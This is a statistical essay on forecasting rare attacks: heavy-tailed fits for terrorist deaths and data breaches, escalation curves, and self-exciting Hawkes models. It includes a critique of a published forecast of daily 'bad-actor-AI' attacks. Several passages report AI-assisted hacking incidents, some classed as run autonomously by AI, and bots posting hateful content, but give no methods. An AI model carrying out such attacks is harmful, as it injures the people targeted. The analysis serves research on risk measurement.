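The attack on New York killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest in the data. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether it was a freak event or something the record of smaller attacks should have led people to expect. They used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and worked as follows:

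1. They removed the New York attack, with its 2,749 deaths, so that it could not influence its own estimated probability. The largest remaining event was the truck bombing at Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, with about 500 deaths.
2. From the remaining attacks they drew a new sample of the same size at random, putting each attack back after drawing it, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap.
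3. They fitted a tail model to the new sample and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the tail would kill 2,749 people or more.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times. The average gave the estimate, and the spread gave a 90% interval.

A likelihood test could not distinguish between the power-law, log-normal and stretched exponential models of the tail. The log-normal fit better than the power law by 0.28 standard errors, and the stretched exponential fit worse than the power law by 0.77, so the paper reports all three.

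| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cut-off fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, cut-off estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The interval is widest when the cut-off is allowed to vary. About half of the samples put the cut-off at 9 or 10 deaths, but 15% put it at 4 or 5, and those had heavier tails, with an average exponent of 2.21. Data from a second source, the Global Terrorism Database, gave a probability of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. Clauset and Woodard had decided to call the attack an outlier only if its probability fell below 1%, and every model's estimate was well above that.

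The power-law figure is easy to reproduce by hand. Take an exponent of 2.4, a cut-off of 10 deaths and 1,000 attacks above it (the data have 994). The chance that any one of them reaches 2,749 deaths is

(2,749 / 10)^−1.4 = 0.000385

or about 1 in 2,600. Among 1,000 attacks the expected number is 0.385, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.385, or 32%. With an exponent of 2.2 the same steps give 69%, and with 2.6 they give 12%.

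### The forecasts for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard then put the New York attack back into the data and forecast the chance of at least one attack of that size, anywhere in the world, in the decade from 2012. The recent past was a poor guide to the number of future attacks. Deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard therefore used three scenarios for the number of deadly attacks and assumed that about 8.3% of them would kill ten people or more, as before.

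| Tail model | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year ("status quo") | 10,000 a year ("pessimistic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

No attack in those ten years killed 2,749 or more people. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State's massacre of Iraqi cadets at Camp Speicher, near Tikrit, in June 2014, which killed roughly 1,500 to 1,700 people. That August the same group attacked the Yazidis around Sinjar, killing an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 people. That campaign would exceed the threshold if a database recorded it as one event, but the RAND-MIPT rules define an event as an attack on one target in one place on one day, which would divide the killings among many entries.

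The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Under the status quo scenario, the power law scores 0.21, the stretched exponential 0.09 and the log-normal 0.04.

The world was more violent than that scenario. The Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, recorded very roughly 5,000 deadly attacks a year over the decade. At that rate, the chance of such an attack is about 79% under the fitted power law and 42% under the fitted log-normal, so a decade without one is 2.7 times as likely under the log-normal. This is mild evidence for the thinner tail, and a single yes-or-no outcome over ten years can't provide much more.

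### Objections to the estimate

The journal printed six comments on the paper, all under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging came from Reich and Porter (2013), who refitted the data with a generalized Pareto distribution. Its probability of exceeding y is

(1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where μ is the cut-off, σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The power law is the special case in which σ = μξ. A separate scale gives the curve more freedom, and the answer then depends heavily on the cut-off.

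| Cut-off (deaths) | Attacks above it | ξ | Chance of an attack the size of 11 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 |

Reich and Porter doubt that 853 attacks with more than 10 deaths are comparable to 11 September. They draw an analogy with rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the rain but tropical storms produce most of the extremes, so data on thunderstorms are a poor guide to tropical storms.

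Mohler (2013) found that the method can also choose a cut-off that fits mid-sized attacks well and the largest ones badly, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is insensitive to the few most extreme events. For attacks with explosives, the original model put the chance of an event the size of 11 September at 37%, but this estimate fell to about 4% when Mohler let the slope change at 80 deaths. An exponent of 2.4 also implies a 1% chance that the largest of 994 attacks kills more than about 37,000 people, which is hard to believe of attacks with knives or guns.

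The intervals may be too narrow as well. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran the published code 1,000 times on artificial data with a known true probability. The 90% interval contained that probability about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

Gill (2013) argues that attacks over forty years do not come from one unchanging distribution, and that the data omit plots that governments foiled. Deaths are also an imperfect measure of a terrorist attack. In May 2013, the murder of one soldier by two men in London spread far more fear in Western countries than a series of attacks in Iraq that killed 449 people. Schoenberg (2013) notes that deciding where one event ends and another begins is often a matter of judgement, and that publishing a forecast can change what people do. Earthquake researchers sometimes get a better fit from a power law that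 tapers off at the top, and he suggests that such a curve might make 11 September an outlier after all.

White (2013) warns that a probability can sound more alarming when it covers a long period. A chance of 11–35% over forty years works out at around 1 in 100,000 per day. Past frequencies can also be a poor guide to rare human acts. Assassins killed three US presidents between 1865 and 1901, and White calculates that a forecaster in 1902 would have expected five more such deaths in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

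In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defend the power law because it was the only tail model with a published mechanism and because simple models are less likely to overfit. They concede that there is no settled statistical method for choosing the cut-off, because raising it also shrinks the sample.

The overfitting argument has some force against the bottom row of Reich and Porter's results, which rests on 33 attacks. The argument from mechanism is weaker, since nobody had tested the assumptions behind the proposed mechanisms. The probability of an attack five times larger than any other in the sample depends on the shape of the curve in a range with no data. The estimates run from nearly zero to about a third, and reporting that whole range is fairer than reporting any single figure in it.

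### Data breaches

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 breaches of personal information, mostly in the United States, from 2000 to November 2008. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a power law with α = 1.7 ± 0.1 (the paper gives α − 1, or 0.7). Breaches at least ten times larger were only about five times rarer, compared with about 25 times rarer for terrorist attacks at an exponent of 2.4.

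The mean is infinite at that exponent, so the total number of stolen records grows faster than the number of breaches. By their calculation, the total grows as time to the power 1.4 even if breaches occur at a constant rate, so doubling the length of time multiplies it by about 2.6. The distribution was the same for companies, universities, government bodies and medical institutions, and it did not change over the period studied.

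The data contain fewer breaches of under 70,000 records than the power law predicts, which Maillart and Sornette attribute to missing reports. They roughly estimate that malicious software exposed around 50 million Americans through their home computers, but hardly any of those small thefts appeared in the list. Fitting only the tail avoids most of this problem because large breaches are hard to hide.

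Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different conclusion by fitting all sizes at once. They tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 US breaches since 2005 from the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, and only the log-normal fit the data. The median size was 3,141 exposed records for malicious breaches and 383 for accidental ones, such as lost laptops. They found no trend over ten years in breach size or in the daily number of breaches, which followed a negative binomial distribution.

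They concluded that much of the alarm about breaches came from random variation. One industry report had described a huge one-year rise in exposed records, 282% after a correction. In their simulations, with no change in the underlying process, rises that large occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. They also report that the number of breaches rose by 62% in 14% of comparisons, but that is hard to reconcile with their own fitted rates. Those imply about 206 breaches a year with a standard deviation of around 17, so a 62% jump should almost never happen. The argument from random variation therefore holds for total losses but is much weaker for the number of breaches.

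Edwards and colleagues also made forecasts from September 15, 2015, that can now be checked. They gave a 53.6% chance of a breach of at least 10 million records within a year, and Experian disclosed one of 15 million about two weeks later. They gave a 25.7% chance of a breach of at least 80 million within three years. Yahoo announced in September 2016 that thieves had taken data on 500 million accounts, and by October 2017 it had acknowledged a separate theft that affected all 3 billion of its accounts. Equifax disclosed a breach in September 2017 that affected about 147 million people.

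The fitted log-normal gives about a 3% chance of a breach of 500 million records in those three years, and about 0.3% for 3 billion. Maillart and Sornette's older power law, applied to the 80 or so breaches above 70,000 records that the newer model implies, gives about 15% and 5% for the same sizes. The heavier tail did better here, the reverse of the result for terrorism. The thousands of small breaches mainly determine the shape of a log-normal fitted to every breach, and Edwards and colleagues had noticed that their largest breaches deviated from the curve.

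A model that capped the size of breaches did even worse. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and that this limit would rise by 50% within five years. Yahoo's breach was ten times the raised limit.

### From records to money

Converting the number of breached records into financial losses adds further uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues applied two cost models to the same simulated breaches. A flat cost of $201 per record gave a three-year total of $8.9 billion to $179 billion, while a formula in which the cost per record falls as breaches get larger gave $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion.

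Direct data on money lost to cybercrime suggest a thinner tail than the breach data. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports a finite mean loss in a model fitted to complaints that victims filed with the French gendarmerie. This makes sense for fraud, because a victim can lose only what they own or can borrow. The finding applies to people who complained to the police and doesn't rule out a very heavy tail among thefts from large companies.

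Insurers need to know whether the mean loss is finite because pooling many independent risks normally makes the average loss predictable. If the mean is infinite, a larger pool brings larger losses without making the average predictable. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) notes that research had not yet given insurers a proven test of which heavy-tailed cyber risks they could safely pool.

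### The number of events

A power law describes how common large events are relative to small ones, but it does not predict how many events there will be. The chance of a very large event depends on that number as much as on the exponent. In the worked example, the expected number of attacks with 2,749 deaths or more is the number of attacks above the cut-off multiplied by the chance that each one is that deadly. The table repeats the calculation for fewer and more attacks.

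| Exponent | 200 attacks above the cut-off | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 21% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 2.4 | 7% | 32% | 85% |
| 2.6 | 2.5% | 12% | 47% |

Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended more on the scenario than on the tail model. In the status quo scenario, the forecast probability ranged from 19% to 46% across tail models. With the power law, it ranged from 12% to 94% across scenarios. Mohler made this point in his comment and forecast the number of attacks directly, using a model in which the attack rate drifts but tends to return to its average. He forecast between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths over the decade, compared with about 1,650 in the status quo scenario.

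Maillart and Sornette also found that the distribution of breach sizes held steady while the number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off. They interpreted the rise as growth in the threat. Some of it probably occurred because breaches became more likely to be reported, since many US states were passing laws in those years that required companies to disclose them.

If better reporting alone doubles the recorded count, a small estimated chance of a catastrophe roughly doubles with it. The best protection is to count only events above a cut-off high enough that nearly all of them are recorded. The count also depends on how events cluster in time, which self-exciting models describe.

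### Whether AI incidents could support a fit

The formula uses the ratio x / x_min, so it needs sizes that can be meaningfully divided, such as deaths, dollars or records. The severity scores in MIT's tracker don't work because a score of 4 does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 2. A scale whose steps were ranges of money or people, such as $1 million to $10 million, would work because the exponent can be estimated from the number of events in each range.

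No single unit would measure all the harms in the database, such as a defamatory deepfake, a wrongful arrest and a stolen pension. Gill's comparison of the London and Iraq attacks shows how much a single measure can miss even within terrorism. Fraud is the most promising category because prosecutors and victims usually state the loss in money.

The sample would still be small. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 operations for 2025, including failed attempts with no loss. If 50 events had usable losses above the cut-off, the standard error of an exponent near 2.4 would be about 0.2. Exponents one standard error below and above that, 2.2 and 2.6, give 69% and 12% in the worked example.

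Selective reporting would add a bias that more data cannot remove. If a loss ten times larger is twice as likely to reach the news, the recorded losses follow a power law whose exponent is too low by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, so a true exponent of 2.4 looks like 2.1. In the worked example, this error alone raises the estimate from 32% to 87%. Fitting a power law to AI-enabled fraud losses would require a source that records small and large losses about equally well, such as bank or police data, and those records would have to note whether the fraudster used AI.

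## Escalation curves and the forecast of daily AI attacks by mid-2024

An escalation curve can forecast the number of attacks when attackers speed up with practice. The idea comes from manufacturing, and Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* explains that people tend to get faster at a hard task the more often they do it, whether they are building aeroplanes or performing surgery. Researchers have fitted the curve to attacks by insurgents and terrorists, and in 2023 one group used it to forecast that AI attacks would soon be almost daily.

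### Fitting the curve

An escalation curve gives the nth gap between attacks as

τ_n = τ_1 × n^(−b)

where τ_1 is the first gap and b is the escalation exponent. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days and the hundredth is 10. When b is zero the gaps stay the same, and when b is negative they lengthen.

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line,

log τ_n = log τ_1 − b × log n

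which makes it easy to fit:

1. List the days on which an attack happened, counting several attacks on one day as one, because a gap of zero has no logarithm.
2. Work out the number of days between each entry and the next.
3. Plot the logarithm of each gap against the logarithm of its number in the sequence.
4. Draw the best straight line. Its slope is −b, and its height at n = 1 gives τ_1.

The fitted τ_1 comes from the whole line, so it can differ a good deal from the first gap that actually occurred.

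The forecaster gets a date by adding up the gaps between attacks. How fast attacks accumulate depends mainly on whether b is below or above 1. If b is below 1, the total number of attacks grows as time to the power 1/(1 − b), which is the square of time when b = 0.5. If b is exactly 1, the total grows exponentially. If b is above 1, the gaps shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. With a first gap of 100 days and b = 2, the curve predicts infinitely many attacks within about 164 days, so a curve that steep has to break down at some point.

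### Fatal attacks in Afghanistan and Iraq

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, fitted the curve separately for each province to days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, using deaths listed on iCasualties.org up to the summer of 2010. They left out attacks that killed no soldiers because these happened almost every day, so the intervals between them could not shrink. The escalation therefore depended on counting only the days when soldiers were killed.

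Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days for a fit. In those that did, b was spread around 0.5, with a few values above 1. In the Afghan provinces, b was also closely linked to the fitted first gap:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀ τ_1 − 1.25

with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A first gap of 84 days corresponds to b = 0.5 and one of 297 days to b = 1, so the provinces that started most quietly escalated fastest.

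If the link holds, two fatal days are enough for a forecast. The gap between them gives b, and the curve then gives every later gap. Johnson and colleagues tested this on improvised bombs in Kandahar and Kabul and on all hostile deaths in Farah, each time estimating the link without that province's data. The forecasts ran years ahead and came surprisingly close, and even the worst forecast among the other provinces had the right order of magnitude. Later fatal days tended to fall after their forecast dates, which Johnson and colleagues attribute to the military getting better at disrupting attacks. The version published in *Science* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011) extends the pattern to terrorist groups worldwide.

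The link between a curve's starting gap and its steepness may be partly an artefact of the fitting. Any set of curves that follows this link must cross at one point, here a gap of about 24 days around the thirteenth fatal day. Noisy data can produce such a crossing even if the provinces are unconnected. If several provinces have similar typical gaps in the middle of their series, a line that noise makes steeper must also start higher. Johnson and colleagues suggest instead that the link arose because insurgents in different provinces faced the same opponent and copied each other's tactics.

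The forecasts are also very sensitive to the first gap, the only one they use. The link puts daily attacks about six years away if that gap is 200 days, about 20 years away if it is 100 days, and about 2,100 years away if it is 50 days. The length of a single gap depends largely on chance. If attacks began as a Poisson process averaging one every 100 days, the first gap would have a one in five chance of being shorter than 24 days, in which case the link gives a negative b and no escalation.

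In Iraq the gaps stopped shrinking around the time of the American troop surge and then lengthened, so b turned negative. The paper splits each Iraqi series where the running average of the gaps was lowest, a point nobody could have located in advance, and compares only the earlier part with Afghanistan.

The value of b also changed partway through other conflicts. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues measured it over a moving window of 50 US drone strikes in Pakistan and in Yemen, and in both countries it went from strongly positive to strongly negative. They suspect the cause was constraints inside the US government, since the targets could do little to stop the strikes. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* reports that in the run-up to very deadly attacks, the gaps between attacks shrank over the first half of the sequence and lengthened over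 the second. In all of these cases, extrapolating from the early gaps would have predicted far too many attacks.

### Why the gaps might shrink

Johnson and colleagues explain the curve with an arms race in which each side keeps adapting to the other. Biologists name such contests after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay in the same place. In this model the insurgents are the Red Queen, and their lead over the army changes by one step at each fatal day. If the steps are independent and equally likely to go up or down, their variances add, so after n steps the lead has a variance of n and a typical size of √n. If fatal days come at a rate proportional to the lead, the gaps between them shrink as 1/√n, which makes b equal to 0.5.

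If the steps are not independent, b can take other values. It is 1 when each success makes the next one easier, because the lead then grows in proportion to n, and 0 when the army immediately cancels each advance. Walks that fall below zero represent the quiet provinces, which would explain why only about half of the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve.

This account can accommodate almost any b from zero upwards, so the fits do little to test it. The √n also describes the average over many walks, while a single walk wanders up and down. And since the walk moves only on fatal days, it is hard to see how the lead would keep changing in a province with hardly any fatal days. The *Science* version, as quoted in the blog post *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, presents it as a strength that the theory "does not require knowledge of specific adaptation or counteradaptation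 mechanisms". In *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) consider this a weakness, because nothing connects real events to the abstract race.

Their own explanation is recruitment. Each cell of a terrorist group takes a roughly fixed time to plan an attack. The attack brings publicity and new members, who form more cells that plan attacks in parallel. If every attack adds the same number of recruits, the group grows in proportion to the number of attacks, so the gaps between attacks shrink as 1/n and b is 1.

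Clauset and Gleditsch fitted the escalation curve to attacks by 910 groups from 1968 to 2008 and found b = 1.0 ± 0.1. The estimate was 1.7 ± 0.5 for religious groups and 0.1 ± 0.3 for reactionary groups, though there were only five reactionary groups. Larger groups also had shorter gaps between attacks, as they must if the explanation is right. The most active groups levelled off at about one attack a day or one a week. Attacks did not become more or less deadly as groups gained experience, which supports forecasting frequency and severity separately.

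The gaps between attacks vary widely around the average. About a third are estimated to be more than ten times longer or shorter than the typical gap at that point in a group's history. Pooling the groups may also exaggerate the escalation, because groups that seldom attack drop out of the later part of the average, leaving the ones that attacked frequently from the start.

Work on a different explanation, learning from failure, helps gauge the size of this effect. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats an attempt as a bundle of components. For each component, the attacker either makes a new version, which takes time, or reuses the best one from recent attempts. As good versions accumulate, the attacker has less to redo and attempts come faster. In this model, b lies between 0 and 1, and an attacker who draws on too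 few past attempts never speeds up.

They tested the model on researchers applying for grants, start-up founders, and terrorist groups in the Global Terrorism Database, where they defined a failure as an attack that killed nobody. Among groups that eventually killed someone, b was 0.67 ± 0.14. When they compared each group only with itself, b fell to 0.41 ± 0.17. The margins overlap, but a drop would be expected if pooling inflates b. Groups that never succeeded did not speed up.

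Learning from failure could explain escalation by a fraudster who reuses scripts and cloned voices, but failed attempts are rarely recorded, so the gaps between attempts would be hard to observe. The recruitment explanation depends on labour being scarce. Clauset and Gleditsch wrote in 2012 that even cyber-terrorism would probably not scale up without advances in general AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* now classes 25 of its 289 attacks as run by the AI on its own and another 67 as semi-autonomous. An attacker who can add AI agents instead of recruits could go from one attack a month to many a day without a run of earlier successes, and a curve fitted to the gaps between early attacks would not predict the increase.

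### The forecast

*Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, August 2023) forecast that "bad-actor-AI" attacks would occur almost daily by early 2024. The journal version, *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, January 2024), changed the date to mid-2024, still before that year's US election.

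Johnson and colleagues studied social media, where they counted a community as a bad actor if at least two of its 20 latest posts contained hate speech, extreme nationalism or racial identitarianism. These communities and the mainstream ones they linked to had more than a billion members. The researchers expected bad actors to produce hateful posts continuously with small language models such as GPT-2, which run on a laptop and lack the filters of larger models.

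The forecast date does not rely on data about AI attacks, because such activity was "too new to have any reliable event data". Instead, they used numbers from two other kinds of attack that Johnson's group had studied in 2013: automated trading algorithms attacking US financial markets, and cyberattacks on US infrastructure. From plots of these numbers they chose log τ_1 ≈ 2, a first gap of about 100 days, and log β ≈ 2, where β is their symbol for b.

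They note that 100 days also roughly matches the time between ChatGPT's launch and the next wave of similar systems in 2023. But the curve is calculated from the time between attacks, and there is no obvious reason for that to equal the time between product releases.

The journal article also models how moderators could contain hateful communities that have linked into clusters. If moderators only break the links, cluster sizes follow a power law with exponent 2 + r²/(2r + 1), where r is the moderators' strength relative to the communities'. At equal strength the exponent is 2.33, so the variance is infinite and very large clusters can appear at any time. The variance becomes finite once moderators are about 2.4 times as strong. These results don't depend on the forecast date.

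### Recalculating the date

With a first gap of 100 days, the date when the gap falls to one day depends almost entirely on b. The table gives that date, counting from ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022.

| b | Where the value comes from | Attacks needed | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | log₁₀ β = 2, taken literally | 2 | 100 days | March 2023 |
| 2 | "log β" read as β | 10 | 155 days | May 2023 |
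| 1 | Growing groups | 100 | 519 days | May 2024 |
| 0.67 | Learning from failure | about 970 | 7 years | 2030 |
| 0.57 | The Afghan link between b and first gap | about 3,200 | 20 years | end of 2042 |
| 0.5 | Coin-toss Red Queen | 10,000 | 54 years | 2077 |

The literal reading can't be the intended one, because with b = 100 the second gap would be far shorter than a billionth of a second. The 2011 link relates b itself, not its logarithm, to log τ_1, so "log β" may be a mistake for β. But b = 2 gives a forecast date of May 2023, three months before the preprint came out.

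Two readings do give dates near the published ones. If b = 1 and the count starts at ChatGPT's launch, daily attacks arrive in May 2024. This is close to the journal's date but not the preprint's, although both versions state the same inputs. Alternatively, b could be 2 and the count could start when each version appeared. Counting 155 days from the beginning of August 2023 gives early January 2024, and counting from the journal's publication on January 23, 2024, gives late June. This reproduces both dates, but it would also mean that the forecast date was about five months after each version appeared.

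Neither version's main text gives a start date or shows the calculation, and the preprint lists no supplementary section on timing, so readers cannot reproduce the forecast from the stated inputs alone. The value of b matters far more than the missing start date. Changing b from 1 (the average for terrorist groups) to 0.5 (the middle of the range for Afghan provinces) moves the forecast date by more than half a century.

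### Whether the forecast came true

Johnson and colleagues describe their predictions as speculative, but also quantitative and testable. Testing the forecast of daily attacks requires a definition of an attack that would let someone count them, but they refer to "activity", "attacks" and "successful events" without defining any of these terms.

If a single hateful post counts as an attack, the forecast was already out of date when it was made. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released bots on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and they wrote thousands of messages within days. The bots used a language model trained on the board's posts, which the journal article cites. If an attack means a documented operation in which the attacker used AI, the forecast was well off. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 27 for 2024, or one every 13.6 days, and only one of them is dated June. Even in 2026,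 up to November 17, the average gap was 1.8 days.

The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024, or one every 1.6 days, which some people would call almost daily. That count includes accidents such as self-driving-car crashes.

Underreporting makes the forecast even harder to judge. If the tracker listed fewer than about one in 14 attacks in 2024, the true number was already above one a day. That is quite likely, because few scams are written up. But if unreported attacks count, attacks may have been daily well before 2024, and a forecast that would be correct for almost any date has little value. Johnson and colleagues also gave no probability or range of dates, so their forecast can't be given a Brier score, unlike the earlier forecasts of large terrorist attacks.

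### Fitting the curve to recorded AI-assisted attacks

Johnson and colleagues also wrote that real events would allow better estimates of τ_1 and b. The totals in *AI Hacking Incidents* allow rough ones. If the curve holds, the running total grows as time to the power 1/(1 − b), so any two totals are enough to estimate b. Counting from January 1, 2023, the total was 5 after one year and 32 after two. Doubling the time thus multiplied the total by 6.4, or about 2^2.68, which gives a b of about 0.63.

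| Up to | Total attacks | Average gap since previous row | b implied by the last two totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 5 | 73 days | |
| End of 2024 | 32 | 13.6 days | 0.63 |
| End of 2025 | 112 | 4.6 days | 0.68 |
| November 17, 2026 | 289 | 1.8 days | 0.73 |

On a true escalation curve the last column would stay constant, but here it climbs. Changing the starting point doesn't remove the drift. Counting from April 2023, the month of the first entry, b rises from 0.54 to 0.71. Another method, which compares each year's average gap with the number of attacks reached by the middle of that year's entries, puts b at 0.81 between 2024 and 2025 and 0.90 between 2025 and 2026.

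The drift matters for forecasting. At the end of 2024, a forecaster using the first two totals and b = 0.63 would have expected 95 attacks by the end of 2025 and 189 by November 17, 2026. The list has 112 and 289 attacks for those dates, so the second forecast was 35% too low. Projected from the latest total, recorded attacks become daily in July 2028 if b = 0.63 and in April 2027 if b = 0.73.

Different mechanisms can produce the same value of b, so it is weak evidence of why the gaps between attacks shrink. Suppose new people take up AI for crime at a steady rate and each attacks at a constant pace. The number of attackers then grows in proportion to time, and the total number of attacks grows with the square of time. This gives b = 0.5, the same value as in the coin-toss Red Queen model. If the number of attackers grows exponentially, b is 1, as it is for a terrorist group that recruits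 after every attack.

Better reporting alone could also account for every number in the table. If there had been 400 attacks every year, and the share reaching the list had been 1.25% in 2023, 6.75% in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 50% in 2026, the list would contain the same totals and the fit would give the same rising b. A fortyfold improvement in reporting is hard to believe, so some of the growth is probably real, but even a modest rise in reporting would raise the fitted b.

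A fairer test would follow one attacker at a time, such as a fraud ring or state hacking group, and measure the gaps between its operations. These sequences are usually short. Yin and colleagues had data on 3,178 organisations from the Global Terrorism Database, but could measure how the gaps between failed attacks changed over four attempts at most.

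## Self-exciting models of attacks that come in clusters

Self-exciting processes suit attacks that arrive in bursts, because each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. They are also called Hawkes processes, after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced them in 1971. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) lists epidemics, earthquakes and crime among their applications. Self-exciting models have fitted records of terrorism, war deaths, burglaries and data breaches better than constant-rate models have. But attacks can also cluster without prompting one another, and a fitted model can then show contagion that doesn't exist.

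### How one event raises the rate

At time t, the expected number of events per day is

λ(t) = μ + n × Σ ω × e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where the sum runs over all past events and t_i is the date of the ith one.

The baseline μ is the rate of events that no earlier event triggered. The branching ratio n is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. The decay rate ω sets how quickly the effect fades, and 1/ω is the average delay between an event and one it directly triggers. Each new event immediately raises the rate by nω. Exponential decay is the most common choice, but *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) allows any positive function of the time since the event. The branching ratio is then the area under that function.

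The process can also be viewed as a set of families. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) explains that baseline events arrive as a Poisson process, and that each can have offspring, which can have offspring of their own. If n is below 1, families die out, and their average size is 1 + n + n² + ... = 1/(1 − n). The long-run rate is therefore μ/(1 − n), and a fraction n of all events are offspring. If n is above 1, each event more than replaces itself on average, and the rate can grow without limit.

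### A worked example

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 events a day and the branching ratio is 0.5. Families then contain two events on average, so the long-run rate is 0.4 events a day, or 12 in 30 days.

The count varies more than a Poisson count because events arrive in families. On average, six families start in 30 days. When n is 0.5, family size has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so its mean square is 2² + 4 = 8. The variance of the total count is the expected number of families times that mean square, 6 × 8 = 48, which is four times the Poisson variance of 12. The standard deviation is therefore 6.9 instead of 3.5, and a rough 95% prediction interval is 0 to 26 events, compared with 5 to 19 for a Poisson process.

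The interval widens by a factor of 1/(1 − n), which is also the average family size. It is twice as wide when the branching ratio n is 0.5 and ten times as wide when n is 0.9, so a small error in a high branching ratio makes a large difference to the forecast.

The factor of four holds only if the window is much longer than the families last, because a short window cuts some of them off. Over 30 days, the variance is 3.8 times the Poisson value when the average delay is 1 day, 3.0 times when it is 5 days, and 2.1 times when it is 15 days.

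The model also makes the forecast depend on what has just happened. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, who use it to decide how a firm's security spending should respond to attacks, give the expected count for the next T days as

ΛT + (λ_now − Λ) × (1 − e^(−γT)) / γ

in slightly different notation, where Λ is the long-run rate, λ_now is the current rate and γ = ω(1 − n). Take an average delay of 5 days. After a long quiet spell, the current rate is the baseline of 0.2, and the forecast for the next 30 days is 10.1 events. Eight attacks in a single day would push the rate up to 1.0 and the 30-day forecast to 17.7. Over a whole year, however, the two forecasts are 144 and 152. A burst therefore matters to a team that is planning next month's shifts, but it hardly changes a yearly total,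 which depends mainly on the baseline and the branching ratio.

### Violence in Iraq and Indonesia

In *Self-Exciting Point Process Models of Civilian Deaths in Iraq*, Lewis, Mohler and colleagues used Iraq Body Count's records of violent incidents from March 2003 to the end of 2007. Iraq Body Count requires at least two reliable news sources for each entry. They counted incidents, not deaths, so a car bomb that killed fourteen people was one event.

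They doubted that the baseline had stayed constant through an occupation and a civil war, so they tried four versions: one that was constant, one that changed in steps, one that rose in a straight line, and one that followed a smoothed curve of the incidents themselves. They compared each version with a Poisson model that had the same baseline but no self-excitation, using Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for each parameter. A lower AIC is better, and a difference of ten points is usually decisive.

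| Area | Incidents | AIC gain from self-excitation, constant baseline | AIC gain, smoothed baseline | Branching ratio, constant baseline | Branching ratio, smoothed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karkh (Baghdad) | 2,278 | 2,425 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Mosul | 1,300 | 800 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Fallujah | 501 | 325 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Najaf | 149 | 65 | 46 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Self-excitation improved the fit in every case, but in Karkh about 99% of the improvement disappeared when the baseline rate could vary over time. The share of incidents there that were triggered by earlier ones fell from 94% to 36%. The paper reports roughly one offspring per incident in three of the four areas, but the formula for its smoothed model multiplies that number by the share of the rate assigned to self-excitation. The last column of the table includes this multiplication.

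The lower figures may instead understate contagion. In Karkh the curve smoothed the incidents over at least 80 days, while the average delay was about 15 days. A long chain of reprisals would look much like a rise in the baseline, so the curve would absorb some of the contagion. Lewis and colleagues didn't test any forecasts, and their baseline couldn't have produced any because it was smoothed from later incidents as well as earlier ones.

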